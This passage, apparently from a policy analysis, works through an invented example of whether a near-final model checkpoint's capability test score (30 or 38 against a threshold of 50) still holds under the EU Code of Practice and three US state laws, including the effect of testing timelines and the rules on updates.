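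Under the EU Code, whether a developer can rely on a checkpoint's test result depends on how close the score was to the threshold. In the earlier invented case, the checkpoint scored 30 against a threshold of 50. Adding the same allowances for sampling error and elicitation, plus three weeks of progress at the same monthly rate, brings the total to about 44.6, which is below the threshold. If the developer has good evidence for these allowances, it can reasonably argue that the old result still applies.

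If the checkpoint had scored 38, the same calculation would give about 53, and the developer could no longer rule out the capability. It would have to run better tests or assume the model had crossed the threshold. In the three states, the developer could publish either result and release the model, as long as it followed its own framework and didn't mislead anyone.

The Code's suggested testing time is 20 business days. If testers started when the developer saved the checkpoint, they would finish a week after the planned release, so the developer would have to start testing a week earlier or postpone the launch by a week. Giving testers 20 business days with the final checkpoint would postpone the launch by four weeks, with no further training in the meantime.

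If the developer had already released the near-final checkpoint, perhaps as a preview, the American laws would instead treat the version with three more weeks of training as an update to an existing model. The developer would then have to publish a new report only if the update counted as a substantial modification under its own written criteria.
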